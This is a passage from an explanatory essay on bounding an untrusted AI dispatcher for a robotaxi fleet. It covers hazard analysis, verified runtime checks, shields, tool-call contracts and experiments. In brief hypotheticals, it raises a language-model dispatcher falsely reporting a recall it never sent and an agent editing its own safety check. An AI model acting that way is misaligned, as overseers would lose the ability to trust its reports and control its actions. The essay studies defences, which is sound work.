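Leveson and Thomas turn each unsafe command into a constraint by inverting it. The controller must not give a command in situations where giving it is unsafe, and must give it where withholding it is unsafe. In their main example, an aircraft braking system, they leave the time limits "TBD" (to be determined), but a program cannot test whether a command is "too late" without a number.

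The table does this for the 200-car fleet, with one entry for each way each command can be unsafe. A full analysis would have more entries, including limit (b) under "assign trip, given". The times and data ages are invented.

| Command | Unsafe situation | Limit that a program can test | Oldest data allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign trip, given | The route crosses a closed road | No segment of the route is on the closure list | Closures: 5 minutes |
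| Assign trip, not given | A passenger is waiting in a dangerous place after a breakdown | Another car has the trip within 2 minutes of the breakdown report | Breakdown reports: 30 seconds; car positions: 10 seconds |
| Assign trip, given too late | A flood alert begins between approval and departure | A trip starts only if a check in the previous 30 seconds found no flood alert on its route | Flood alerts: 3 minutes |
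| Assign trip, applied too long | A road ahead closes during the trip | Within 1 minute of each closure update, no remaining route includes a closed segment | Closures: 5 minutes; car positions: 10 seconds |
| Recall vehicle, given | The way to the depot crosses a closed or flooded road | The route has no closed segment and never enters a flood-alert area from outside | Closures: 5 minutes; flood alerts: 3 minutes |
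| Recall vehicle, not given | A car is in an area when a flood alert begins | Every car in the area has a recall order within 1 minute of the alert's arrival | Flood alerts: 3 minutes; car positions: 10 seconds |
| Recall vehicle, given too late | The car can no longer reach an open depot | The order goes out while the car has at least 2 kilowatt-hours more than it needs to reach an open depot | Charge, depot hours and free bays: 1 minute |
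| Recall vehicle, stopped too soon | The dispatcher cancels the recall while the car is still in a flood-alert area | The recall stays in force until the car is outside every flood-alert area | Flood alerts: 3 minutes; car positions: 10 seconds |

In the first recall limit, the phrase "from outside" lets cars that are already in a flood-alert area drive out.

An operator can work out the maximum safe age of the data from how quickly the danger develops. Suppose floodwater can make the lowest roads impassable 10 minutes after an alert is issued. If a car needs up to 6 minutes to leave the area and the dispatcher needs up to 1 minute to send the recall, the alert must reach the dispatcher within 3 minutes. For battery charge, the limit depends on how much energy a car uses between readings. A car that travels at 30 mph and uses 0.3 kilowatt-hours per mile consumes 0.15 kilowatt-hours in a minute,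 which the 2 kilowatt-hour reserve easily covers. In 10 minutes it would consume 1.5 kilowatt-hours, which is most of the reserve.

The analysis has to account for the age of the data because the hazard depends on the road's actual condition, while the program has only a record of it. Even a strict age limit solves only part of this problem, because the program can measure the time since the city recorded a closure, but not the time between a water main bursting and someone recording it. Incident reports include cases of vehicles sent out on outdated information.

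The program also needs a rule for data that is too old. For "assign trip", it can refuse any trip into a flood-prone district until the alerts are up to date. For "recall vehicle", refusing to act could leave cars in the water, so the operator has to choose between recalling cars that may be safe and asking a person to decide.

Several of the limits require the dispatcher to send a command. A runtime check on outgoing commands cannot enforce these limits by itself, because it has nothing to check when the dispatcher fails to send one. The operator needs another program that monitors the time and the state of the fleet, and either raises an alarm or sends the recall itself.

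Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, used STPA in a similar way on a language-model agent that manages a calendar. One requirement was that the agent promptly tell attendees when it changes an event. Because "promptly" is too vague for software to check, they turned this into a rule that each call to the event-editing tool must be directly followed by one email to every attendee. They want a program independent of the agent to enforce both rules that require actions and rules that block them. They tested the idea in a formal model, not on a working agent.

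A person should still check each translation from words into rules. Dantas and Nowroozi cite a benchmark on which language models translated ordinary language into a formal planning language with the correct meaning only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time.

### Why a dispatcher would give an unsafe command

STPA's last step is to work backwards from each unsafe command to its possible causes. Suppose a car in a flood area never receives a recall command. The flood alert may have reached the dispatcher late, or not at all, perhaps because nobody connected the dispatcher to the alert service. The alert may have used a district name that isn't on the dispatcher's map, or a language-model dispatcher may have overlooked it in a long input. Or the dispatcher may have sent the recall correctly, but it never reached the car.

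Hegde and colleagues list several other ways trip assignment could go wrong. The control centre might receive too many requests at once, or an attacker might forge the message to the car. A car might also detect a blocked road but not request another route, so the control centre receives no report of the problem.

Some older methods prompt analysts to ask what would happen if an output were late, wrong or absent. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that for AI the prompts may need to include "is a lie". A language-model dispatcher might report a recall that it never sent, so the operator should confirm recalls from the cars' own positions. Learned policies have no written decision rule for the analyst to inspect, so *RL-STPA* (2026) reinterprets the steps of STPA for policies trained by reinforcement learning.

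Hazard analysis takes a lot of work. Ma and colleagues found 43 high-level hazards and 912 ways in which failures could contribute to them. In Hegde and colleagues' project, finding the undesired commands took 21% of the time, and searching for their causes took 35%.

### Carrying hazards down to machine commands

The limits in the table go no further than the choice of route. *Ensuring Safe Physical AI in Urban Mobility via Hazard-Informed Synthesized Envelopes* (Odinokov and Yavorskiy, 2026) proposes a way to extend hazard analysis to steering and braking.

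The framework has three layers. The symbolic layer contains rules, such as yielding to pedestrians or staying out of restricted areas. The spatial layer turns these into distances and times. For example, "yield to pedestrian" becomes a requirement to stay at least 0.5 metres to the side and to stop before the crosswalk if the pedestrian is within 2 seconds of arriving. The dynamic layer converts the planned path into steering, braking and acceleration the vehicle can physically carry out. Sensor readings feed back to the higher layers, so an unexpected obstacle can change the path and, if the trouble persists, the decision behind it.

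A situation is inside the "safety envelope" only if it satisfies all three layers. Before a command takes effect, a runtime layer changes or rejects it if it would take the situation outside the envelope. If the safety margin becomes too small, the runtime layer hands control to a simpler fallback controller.

Limit (a) would fit in the symbolic layer, but the paper works through only the pedestrian rule in full. It gives the half-metre and two-second figures as illustrations and does not derive them. It also reports no experiments, and Odinokov and Yavorskiy are still building a proof of concept with NVIDIA's simulation software. So far they have demonstrated only a way to organise the work, and their claim that the approach can "guarantee safe urban mobility" goes well beyond that.

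One difficulty with the design is that the envelope depends on machine-learning models, which estimate how close a vehicle is to the edge. Bloomfield and Rushby have more confidence in guards that use no machine learning. The models are also trained on simulated scenarios generated from a list of known hazards, so they may get no training on a hazard that is missing from the list.

### Hazards that nobody listed

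The main objection to hazard analysis is that it cannot show that its list of hazards is complete. Leveson and Thomas call their four categories "provably complete", but this means only that there is no fifth way for a command to be unsafe. An analyst who has never considered flooding can work through all four for "assign trip" and still miss H3. The handbook reports that STPA found every accident scenario that older methods found, and many more. This claim comes from the method's advocates, and even if it is right, the longer list may still have gaps. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that hazard analysis is "not an exact science" and depends on the analyst's skill and experience.

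Unsafe commands are harder to identify in fleets. Baumgart and Punnekkat, in *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, applied STPA to driverless haulers at a quarry, where a central system assigns their missions. They found 15 unsafe commands in a simplified case of handing one hauler over to a remote operator. In one, the central system releases a hauler by mistake, and the hauler may then move with nobody in control. They object that STPA misses combinations of commands, failures that spread, and machines having inconsistent information about the current state, because it examines one command at a time.

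The table for the 200-car fleet would not catch the earlier case of ten cars competing for six depot bays, because each command can pass every test on its own. Leveson and Thomas allow the description of a situation to include earlier commands, so an analyst could write "recalls a car when six others are already heading for the last six bays". Baumgart and Punnekkat therefore seem to overstate the problem when they say that STPA makes such combinations impossible to find, but its four categories do not prompt an analyst to look for them. Baumgart and Punnekkat propose supplementing STPA with a formal model of the machines' states, which can be used to check whether those states agree and whether a safe state remains reachable.

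Language models might help analysts to search more widely at lower cost. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes such a tool and applies STPA to the tool itself. The hazards include a tampered system description that steers the analysis, and a report released before its errors are resolved. An operator that uses AI to find hazards therefore has to check the AI as well, and still has no proof that the list of hazards is complete.

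The best reply to the objection is to keep adding to the list from experience. Yu and colleagues recommend identifying hazards again during operation, to catch those the designers missed. Bloomfield and Rushby point to commercial aviation, where investigators examine all incidents and the regulator can order corrections or ground a fleet. They cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if the fleet keeps operating in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect.

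The San Francisco power cut that stopped Waymo cars in December 2025 prompted a new hazard analysis. In *Using STAMP for the Modeling and Control of Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, Pimentel and Guska (2026) counted congestion and blocked emergency responders as losses. They also extended the method to cover commands that are inadequate for keeping traffic moving. The possible causes they list include power cuts, lost wireless connections and overloaded remote staff. However, the faulty commands they list concern timid driving and wrong advice from remote staff. None is a dispatch command, such as continuing to send cars into a district without power.

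Feedback also depends on what the operator counts as an incident. If a car crosses a flooded underpass and its passenger gets home unharmed, the trip log will probably record a success. To learn from such trips, the operator would have to compare the cars' past positions with corrected records of closures and flood alerts, and count every time a car was in a hazard, even if no one was hurt.

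## Proof: bounding an untrusted dispatcher with a verified check

Hazard analysis gives an operator a list of limits, but nobody can yet prove that a dispatcher built on a large learned policy or a language model will always keep to them. Engineers can instead put a small program between the dispatcher and the vehicles, and prove that this program never lets an unsafe command through. The proof holds however badly the dispatcher behaves, as long as the proof's assumptions are true.

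### Railway interlocking

Railways used this design long before they had computers. An interlocking connects a station's signals to its points, the movable rails that switch a train from one track to another, so that no signal can show green for an unsafe route. A human signaller or a computer can request any route, but the interlocking refuses any that conflicts with one already set for another train.

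Eriksson (2026), in *Why does it fail?*, sets out the logic for a small railway with eight routes. A route is safe when four conditions hold:

- The interlocking has locked the route, which means reserving it for a train.
- All the points along it are in the right position.
- No train occupies any part of it.
- No other locked route shares a section of track with it.

The interlocking must ensure that every green signal leads into a safe route. In logical notation, this is ∀s (proceed(s) → ∃r (entry(s, r) ∧ safe(r))), which means that for every signal s, if s shows "proceed", then some route r starts at s and is safe. The formula has no term for who asked for the route or why.

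To prove the requirement, Eriksson describes the tracks and the interlocking as logical formulas. A program called a solver then searches for a situation that fits the formulas but breaks the requirement. If no such situation exists, the requirement holds in every case that the formulas cover. Modern solvers handle these searches efficiently, even with several million true-or-false variables.

Eriksson then removed one condition from the formula for one signal, that track 1 must be free. The solver found a counterexample in which the signal was green and the points led onto track 1, where a train was standing. Testing would have found this error only if someone had thought to try that case.

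An interlocking that kept every signal at red would satisfy the requirement too, as Eriksson points out, but no train could run. Similarly, a proof that a dispatcher's check never allows an unsafe command does not show that the check allows enough safe ones to run a taxi service.

The formal description can also be wrong. *Failure divergence refinement for Event-B* (2025) reports a bug that researchers found in an existing formal model of an interlocking when they ran another kind of check.

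Even a correct proof applies only to the circuit it describes. In June 2023, the Coromandel Express hit the back of another train near Balasore in India. The signal had shown green for the main line while the points led onto a loop line, according to India Infra Hub's *Human Error, Multiple Lapses Caused Balasore Train Tragedy*. This breached Eriksson's condition on the points. India's Ministry of Railways, in *Status of Balasore Rail Accident Enquiry Report* (2024), blamed lapses in altering the signalling circuit, some of them during work on a level-crossing barrier. The safety commissioner found lapses at multiple levels of the signalling department, The Wire reported. A proof of the original circuit would not have covered the altered one. A dispatcher's check likewise needs a new proof whenever its code changes.

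### Simplex: a simple controller in reserve

An interlocking can reject a request and leave the signal at red, which is usually safe because the train waits. Many machines, such as aircraft, have no equivalent resting state, so they still need a safe command to follow when a bad one is rejected.

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) addresses this problem in factories and defence systems, where managers were keeping outdated control software because a faulty upgrade could stop production. The Simplex architecture lets them try new software without trusting it. A complex controller normally runs the plant, with a simpler, trusted safety controller in reserve. All the complex controller's messages to the rest of the system pass through the safety controller, which can therefore cut it off and take over.

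Sha and colleagues divide the plant's states into operational states, mishaps (which involve damage or injury) and hazardous states, which lie between the two. The safety margin is the shortest distance from an operational state to a mishap. For someone walking near a cliff, it is the distance to the edge.

In the most protected version, three computers run at once, and two of them monitor the one in charge. If its behaviour detectably breaks the agreed limits, the others replace it within two sampling periods. Sha and colleagues state a theorem that this arrangement tolerates an unlimited number of errors in the complex controller's software. They also built a simpler demonstration in which one computer balanced an upright pendulum. Audience members could insert any bug into the control software without making the control worse.

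If a dispatcher repeats its work every two seconds, two sampling periods last four seconds. A car at 30 mph covers about 54 metres in that time. That delay would be far too long for steering, but it rarely matters when choosing a depot.

Sha (2008) explains the principle with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program they cannot verify and a slow one they can. They run the fast one, check that its output is in order, and use the slow one if the check fails or the time runs out. A separate verified component prevents the fast program from adding, deleting or changing any items. The result is always correct, even if a person sorting by hand replaces the fast program.

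A dispatcher's output is harder to check than a sorted list, because nobody can quickly confirm that an assignment is the best one. For such cases, Sha proposes a weaker check that rejects any command that might take the system to a state from which the simple controller could not recover. The check allows all other commands, even if nobody can tell whether they are good.

The Boeing 777 uses this arrangement. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws that Boeing developed for the 747 and had used for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle. For the 200-car fleet, the secondary controller could be a short program that stops assigning trips and sends every car to a depot bay. The main dispatcher could then take any action that still lets this program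 get every car to a bay.

Sha says engineers must still verify that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part runs in time, and that it works correctly despite every fault they assume possible. The first requirement is stricter for a language-model agent than for factory software, since an agent with access to its own check might edit it.

### Shields for learned policies

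In Simplex, engineers write the safety controller by hand. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a check, called a shield, that a computer derives from the limits, written in a formal language, and a simplified model of how the surroundings can behave.

Shield synthesis treats the problem as a game between the system and its environment. The environment makes any move that the model permits, and the system replies with an action. The system loses if it ever reaches an unsafe state. The algorithm computes the winning region, which contains every state from which the system can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. The shield then allows only actions that are certain to keep the system in that region.

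One example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second and between 0 and 1 flow out. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds, so opening it can add up to 6 litres before it can be closed. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because from 94 litres the level could reach 100. A check that only compared the current level with the limit would allow the valve to open at 98 litres, and the level could then reach 100 before the valve could be closed.

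A shield can act before the learned policy and give it a list of safe actions to choose from. The rule filter in DiDi's GenMatch also acts before the policy. A shield can instead act after the policy and replace an unsafe action with a safe one. This second arrangement works with a policy that nobody can retrain, so it would suit an operator that buys its dispatcher from another company. Either shield has to stay in place after training.

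Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield always leaves at least one action available and that it interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some course of events in the model would then lead to a violation. Both results depend on the model. The shield only has to work in surroundings that match the model, so the game counts any event the model rules out as a win for the system. If a faulty pipe delivered 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the tank to 102, and the proof would still be valid.

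### The rule for allowing a command

Simplex and shields both depend on being able to keep the system safe during and after the next command. We can write this requirement as a short rule for a dispatcher's check.

Let x be the state of the fleet, including each car's position and charge, and which roads and depots are open. Let u be a command, and let w be anything in the next step that the operator does not control, such as heavy traffic or a new closure. The next state is f(x, u, w). The model also specifies W, the set of events w that could occur.

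It is not enough for the check to test whether the next state is safe. A car may still have some charge but too little to reach any depot. The check therefore needs a set of states, S, with two properties:

1. Every state in S is safe.
2. From every state in S, at least one command leads to a state in S, whichever event in W occurs.

The check allows command u in state x only if f(x, u, w) is in S for every w in W. If the dispatcher proposes anything else, the check substitutes a command that passes.

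Suppose the fleet starts in S. Property 2 guarantees that the check has at least one command to allow. Any command it allows leads to another state in S, where the same reasoning applies. The fleet therefore never leaves S, so by property 1 it is always safe. "The fleet is in S" is an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every permitted command. The proof does not depend on how the dispatcher chooses its commands, so it holds for an optimiser, a learned policy or a language model.

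*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to find S. The computer starts with the set of all safe states and deletes every state where no command is certain to lead to a state still in the set. Each deletion can leave other states without such a command, so the computer repeats the process until no more states can be deleted.

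Suppose one car is on a straight road with a depot at one end. Each step uses 1 unit of charge, whether the car moves 1 kilometre or waits with its onboard computers running. The only requirement is that the car never runs flat away from the depot. In the first round, the computer deletes states in which the car has 1 unit left and is 2 or more kilometres away, since its next step leaves it flat on the road. In the second round, it deletes states with 2 units left at 3 or more kilometres, because every command leads to a state it has just deleted. In the end, only states with enough charge to reach the depot remain. The computer has derived a small-scale version of limit (b) from the simpler requirement that no car runs flat.

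A computer could not do this for a whole fleet at once. If each of 200 cars could be in 1,000 places at 20 levels of charge, the fleet would have 20,000²⁰⁰ possible states. Operators can instead prove the limit for each car separately, but only if they also account for whatever the cars share, such as depot bays. The check could reserve a bay for each car and refuse any command that would leave a car without one. In the earlier case of ten cars and six bays, it would have had to refuse the command that first made a seventh car depend on that depot, which came before the cars' last trips.

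Some runtime checks predict future states without using an invariant. Tsai and Hariri propose a monitor that predicts a fixed number of steps and rejects a command if any of those steps would break a limit. A command can pass this test and still make a violation unavoidable one step after the prediction ends. In their simulations, some vehicles entered restricted areas even with the monitor running.

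### A trip on 12 kilowatt-hours

The check enforces limit (b) by adding a margin to the energy the car needs and comparing the sum with the car's charge. Suppose a car has 12 kilowatt-hours of charge. The table shows the sum, in kilowatt-hours, before and after the car's nearest depot closes.

| | Nearest depot open | Nearest depot closed |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to the passenger | 2 | 2 |
| Trip | 5 | 5 |
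| Drive to the nearest open depot | 3 | 5 |
| Margin | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Total needed | 11.5 | 13.5 |
| Charge in the car | 12 | 12 |

With the depot open, the check allows the trip with 0.5 to spare. If the depot closes after the check accepts the trip, the car is 1.5 short and the trip breaks the limit. Without the margin, the new total is exactly 12, so the car would reach the second depot with an empty battery if every forecast were perfect.

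The check's arithmetic was correct, but W, its set of possible events, did not include a depot closing during a trip, so the proof did not cover what happened. The operator can fix this in several ways, each of which has a drawback or requires a new assumption.

The operator could include the closure in W. The check would then require enough charge to reach the second depot as well, so it would refuse this trip to any car with less than 13.5 kilowatt-hours, and the fleet would carry fewer passengers. If W allowed every depot to close at any moment, no car on the road would be safe, S would contain no working fleet, and the check would have to refuse every trip. A usable model therefore needs an assumption such as "at most one depot closes in any hour", which someone has to justify from the depots' records.

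Alternatively, a depot could commit to keeping a bay open for every car that already has a reservation, even if it closes to new cars. The original total of 11.5 then remains valid after the closure. However, the proof now depends on the depot's staff and power supply, and a power cut could break the commitment for several cars at once.

The operator could also repeat the check whenever a depot's status changes. This is worth doing, but it only detects the problem. If the car has not set off, the dispatcher can cancel the trip and send the car to charge. If the passenger is already on board, the car has 10 kilowatt-hours left and needs 11.5 to finish the trip, reach the second depot and keep its margin. It needs a different plan, such as driving to an open depot that it can reach from the pickup point using no more than 8.5 kilowatt-hours, where the passenger can change cars. If there is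 no such depot, the recheck comes too late to prevent the violation. To keep the proof valid, the original check would have had to confirm that the car had a fallback at every stage of the trip.

The energy figures are also assumptions. The drives add up to 10 kilowatt-hours before the closure, so the margin covers an overrun of 15%. If a cold night and a traffic jam raised consumption by 20%, the car would use all 12 kilowatt-hours and reach even the nearest depot with an empty battery. The proof needs an upper bound on consumption, which an average from past trips does not provide.

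Finally, the check works only if its data has loaded. On 20 October 2017, four trains ran on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales while the signalling system was not sending them temporary speed restrictions. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), RAIB's official accident investigation, reports that one train approached a level crossing at 80 km/h instead of the 30 km/h needed to give people on the crossing enough warning. Nobody was hurt. According to Network Rail's summary, a computer had restarted automatically the evening before without loading the restrictions, but a screen wrongly showed them as loaded. After a restart, a dispatcher's check should therefore treat every depot as closed until it receives confirmation that the depot is open.

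### Limits that change while a system is running

Corsi and colleagues studied changing limits in a robot that can see only a short distance, so it discovers obstacles as it moves. The robot needs a new shield after each discovery, but computing one from scratch takes time. Preparing every possible shield in advance isn't feasible, since even a 20-by-20 grid has 2⁴⁰⁰ arrangements of blocked squares.

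The method prepares one shield for each square, to be used if that square is blocked. As the robot moves, a program combines the shields for the blocked squares and allows only the commands that all of those shields allow. On a personal computer, this took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step, up to five times faster than computing a new shield from scratch.

Combining shields can leave a car with no permitted command. Suppose the southern road to its depot is closed and it has too little charge for the longer northern one. Limits (a) and (b) each leave a route, but no route satisfies both. Corsi and colleagues' program therefore deletes states with no command that every shield allows, then states that can lead only to those, and so on. An operator that proves each limit separately and runs the checks side by side would miss this step.

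A new shield may also have no safe command for the robot's current position. To avoid a crash, the robot treats everything beyond its view as blocked. If the new shield has no safe command, the robot keeps following the old one, which was designed to keep it safe inside the area it could already see. Corsi and colleagues prove that the robot then always has a safe command if the obstacles do not move.

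Closing a depot breaks this assumption, just as an obstacle would if it appeared in an area the robot had already seen to be clear. Falling back on the old plan does not help, because that plan sends the car to the closed depot. The proof would carry over if depots honoured their reservations by staying open for every car relying on them.

The shield kept the simulated robot safe throughout the experiments, but the robot sometimes got stuck. A robotaxi stuck in a traffic lane may block an ambulance, so an operator's safety limits would also need to specify where a car must not stop.

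### Contracts on tool calls

Software can also check a language-model dispatcher's tool calls against a contract, a formal statement of what must be true before a call goes ahead. Programmers have long used contracts in ordinary software.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that does this for customer-service agents. Under one contract, the agent can use the tool that retrieves an order's details only after it has successfully called another tool to identify the customer, and only if the order belongs to that customer. Another allows a refund only to the original payment method or a gift card.

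Agent-C keeps a record of every call and its result. When the model proposes a new call, Agent-C adds it to the record and translates the contract into a logical formula. A solver checks whether the extended record still complies with the contract. If it doesn't, Agent-C blocks the call and the model has to produce another. With an open model, Agent-C can intervene while the model is writing the call and have it replace a single argument. Companies with closed models don't expose enough of the process for this, so Agent-C has the model rewrite the whole call.

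In tests on retail and airline tasks, compliance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced. The 100% follows from the design, because a call that breaks the contract cannot run. How meaningful that figure is therefore depends on how good the contracts are.

For the 200-car fleet, a contract for limit (c) might require the agent to check a route for flood alerts before assigning a trip on it. It also has to set a maximum age for the result, as the fleet's other limits do, and require the result to be for the same route. Limit (b) fits more naturally as a condition on the fleet's state, just as the refund contract compares a payment method with the company's records. The contract would require the car's recorded charge to cover the sum in the table.

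Agent-C checks whether the proposed call complies, whereas a shield also checks that the agent will have a compliant call available afterwards. This hardly matters for a refund, because the agent can stop and pass the customer to a person. But a dispatcher's contracts need the look-ahead written into them, as in the charge rule. Kamath and colleagues also limit how many times the model can retry, so a dispatcher would need a fallback for when its attempts run out. For example, a verified program could send the recall.

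### Proofs about a neural network

A more direct approach would be to prove that the dispatcher itself never chooses an unsafe command. Researchers have proved properties of neural networks, most famously those built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system takes its advice from a very large table, and researchers trained 45 small neural networks as a compact replacement. Each network receives five numbers describing the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

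Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) developed a solver, Reluplex, to prove statements about these networks. One such statement is that the network will not advise "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is straight ahead, flying towards the drone, and within a given range of distances and speeds. The proof covers every combination of values in that range, which testing could not do.

Verifying these networks is difficult because there are so many cases. Each network has 300 units that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Since each unit can behave in two ways, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Reluplex avoids examining most of them by splitting a unit into its two cases only when necessary. But Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance quickly.

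Even a successful proof establishes little about whether the aircraft will collide, because it covers only one piece of advice at one moment, for inputs within a stated range. Collisions also depend on how the drone responds, what advice comes next and whether the sensors measured the distance correctly.

Corsi and colleagues write that most methods for verifying learned controllers either cannot handle networks of realistic size and complexity or cannot prove that a limit will hold indefinitely. The methods also need access to the network's parameters, which an operator may not have if another company built the dispatcher. Language models are harder still to verify because there is no way to define every text that could contain a report of a flooded road, as an engineer can define "straight ahead and approaching" with ranges of five numbers. An operator can much more easily prove something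 about a check that reads a list of closed roads.

### The dispute over provable safety

Some researchers hope to extend proofs of this kind to AI systems in general, under names such as "Guaranteed Safe AI". Others doubt that mathematical proof can establish much about machines that operate in the physical world among unpredictable people.

The essay *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* responds with a design for a car. It accepts that any proof about a physical system depends on a model of the world. Engineers would prove, for example, that if Newtonian physics is correct, the car will not crash in a certain situation. They would start with a small operating-system core that they can prove free of certain programming errors, then add sensors with measured failure rates. The car would follow Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal set of rules for driving without causing accidents. The AI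 that drives could remain unproved, because simpler, proved code would restrict what it can do.

The guarantee is narrower than the word "safe" suggests. A car that follows the rules should not cause a crash, but another driver can still hit it. The essay's author later added more exceptions, including lightning, meteors and pedestrians who step out where there is no crossing. A sceptic could reasonably take this as a sign that the list of assumptions has no end. Defenders answer that people can examine a written assumption. A city can count how often pedestrians step out unexpectedly, but nobody can list all the ways a neural network might misjudge a street.

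Bloomfield and Rushby call the proposals for Guaranteed Safe AI "speculative", but the simpler guards they recommend are much like the proved code that the essay puts around the driving AI. The two sides therefore agree more on how to build a system than on what to claim about it.

They differ more on perception. If a guard needs machine learning, for example to locate pedestrians, its proof depends on another network. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest layers of guards, in which simpler systems monitor the ones that use AI, until the last layer contains only conventional engineering. The essay relies on sensor failure rates and treats estimating them as largely solved, apart from deliberate attacks. That seems optimistic, since a camera can work perfectly while the network processing its images fails to recognise a person in an unusual costume.

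A dispatcher's check mostly avoids the perception problem, but it still depends on accurate data. Suppose a dispatcher would break a safety limit 100 times a week, 90 times through its own mistakes and 10 times because news of a road closure reached it late. A proved check would stop the first 90, but it would miss the other 10 if it read the same closure list as the dispatcher.

The sceptics are right that calling this fleet provably safe would be misleading, but the proof has narrowed the problem, as the defenders say. The operator can stop looking for unsafe assignments caused by the dispatcher's reasoning and work on learning of closures sooner. The remaining ten cases may still be hard to find, because the check's log will record each as a command that kept to every limit.

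## Controlled experiments: agents with and without runtime checks

In a controlled experiment, researchers run the same dispatching agent with and without a runtime check and compare the results. The comparison can show how the agent behaves when the check rejects its commands, which a proof about the check does not establish. The agent might choose a safe alternative, send the same command again or leave a passenger waiting.

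### How such an experiment works

These experiments usually need a simulator, because testing a check on real cars could mean sending them into floodwater. For the invented 200-car fleet, the simulator would contain the street map, the cars, the passengers' requests and every data feed that the dispatcher reads.

The scenarios have to make it easy for the agent to break a limit. On a dry night with every road open, even a careless dispatcher would comply with limit (c), which forbids starting a trip into an area under a flood alert. A better scenario would put the alert area on the shortest route to a busy station and start the alert a minute before the trip. Experimenters can also deliberately corrupt some of the agent's commands, a technique called fault injection.

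Experimenters run each scenario twice, once with the check and once without, keeping the requests, traffic and weather the same. If they also switched to a newer model between the two runs, they couldn't tell which change had caused any difference in the results.

Experimenters need to count needless refusals, unfinished tasks and added delay as well as violations, because a check that rejected every trip would prevent every violation. Suppose passengers request 1,000 trips on simulated flood nights. Without the check, the dispatcher completes 900 trips, including 60 through areas under an alert. With the check, it completes 780, none of them through such areas. The check eliminates the violations but also reduces the number of safe completed trips from 840 to 780.

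Dantas and Nowroozi recommend reporting the share of tasks that an agent completes both correctly and safely, which in this example drops from 84% to 78%. An operator might well accept that drop, since leaving 120 more passengers without a ride is usually a smaller problem than sending 60 cars through areas under a flood alert. But a report that gave only the number of violations would leave out the additional passengers who didn't get a ride.

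### Rules with a trigger, a condition and an action

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for writing runtime checks. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and an enforcement action. The trigger is an event, such as a command that is about to run. If the condition is true at that moment, the software ends the agent's task, asks a person to approve the command, has the language model reconsider, or carries out an action that an engineer specified in advance. In one example, an agent must wait for the user's approval before sending money to anyone other than a verified family member.

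A rule of this kind for limit (c) could look like this:

```
rule @no_trip_into_flood_alert
trigger
  start_trip
check
  !route_clear_of_flood_alerts(180)
enforce
  invoke_action(hold_car_and_request_new_route)
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". The condition runs a short program that returns "true" only if the flood-alert data is at most 180 seconds old and the route avoids areas under an alert. If the alert feed stops, the program can no longer return "true", so the rule holds the trip.

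The rule holds one car and requests another route for it. AgentSpec's "stop" would end the agent's whole task, which could leave the other 199 cars without a dispatcher. Having a person approve trips would be too slow on a busy night.

The rule is short because most of the logic is in the program that checks its condition. An engineer has to decide, for example, how to handle a trip that starts and ends inside the alert area. The rule as described allows this trip because the car never enters the area, even though it stays in the hazard. An experiment would reveal this gap only if one of its scenarios included such a trip.

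Wang and colleagues tested their rules on three kinds of agent. The cleanest comparison involves a household robot that received harmless instructions and dangerous ones, such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without the rules, the agent carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in a category, but with them it carried out none. The share of harmless tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%, so the rules prevented it from finishing about one in 13 of the harmless tasks it would otherwise have completed.

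The results for a coding agent are less clear. The agent tried to run 422 programs in response to risky instructions, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The paper's headline figure of over 90% fits these counts only without two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the intended fault. Wang and colleagues inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 of them (about one in six) harmless, and let them run.

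For driving, Wang and colleagues used Apollo, a driving system that is not a language model. They took eight scenarios and their rules from FixDrive, an earlier project by some of the same researchers on repairing driving software that breaks traffic laws. In one scenario, the car enters a junction on a red light, and in another it exceeds 30 km/h in fog or rain. With six rules in place, the car complied in every run. They do not report how often it complied without the rules, although the scenarios come from a collection of law-breaking cases.

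"100% compliance" here means that six rules worked in eight scenarios that people had chosen in advance. Even if the eight had been a random sample, eight passes out of eight would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%, at 95% confidence. The result also doesn't cover traffic laws that nobody wrote a rule for. The rules adjust things like speed and following distance, so they would not stop a dispatcher from sending the car to the wrong place.

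Wang and colleagues also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write the rules, and its driving rules worked in only five of the eight scenarios. Its speed rule for fog applied only to the fast lane. For the household robot, it turned a vague instruction about unsafe pouring into a ban on all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a plant. An experiment that counted only violations would have found the problem with the fog rule but not the one with the pouring rule. Current models are much stronger than o1 and would probably write fewer faulty rules.

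Checking a condition took one to three milliseconds, compared with about 10 seconds per task for the household agent and 25 seconds for the coding agent. A dispatcher that repeats its work every two seconds could easily run these checks in each cycle, provided the flood data is already in memory.

### Checking whether a mission is still feasible

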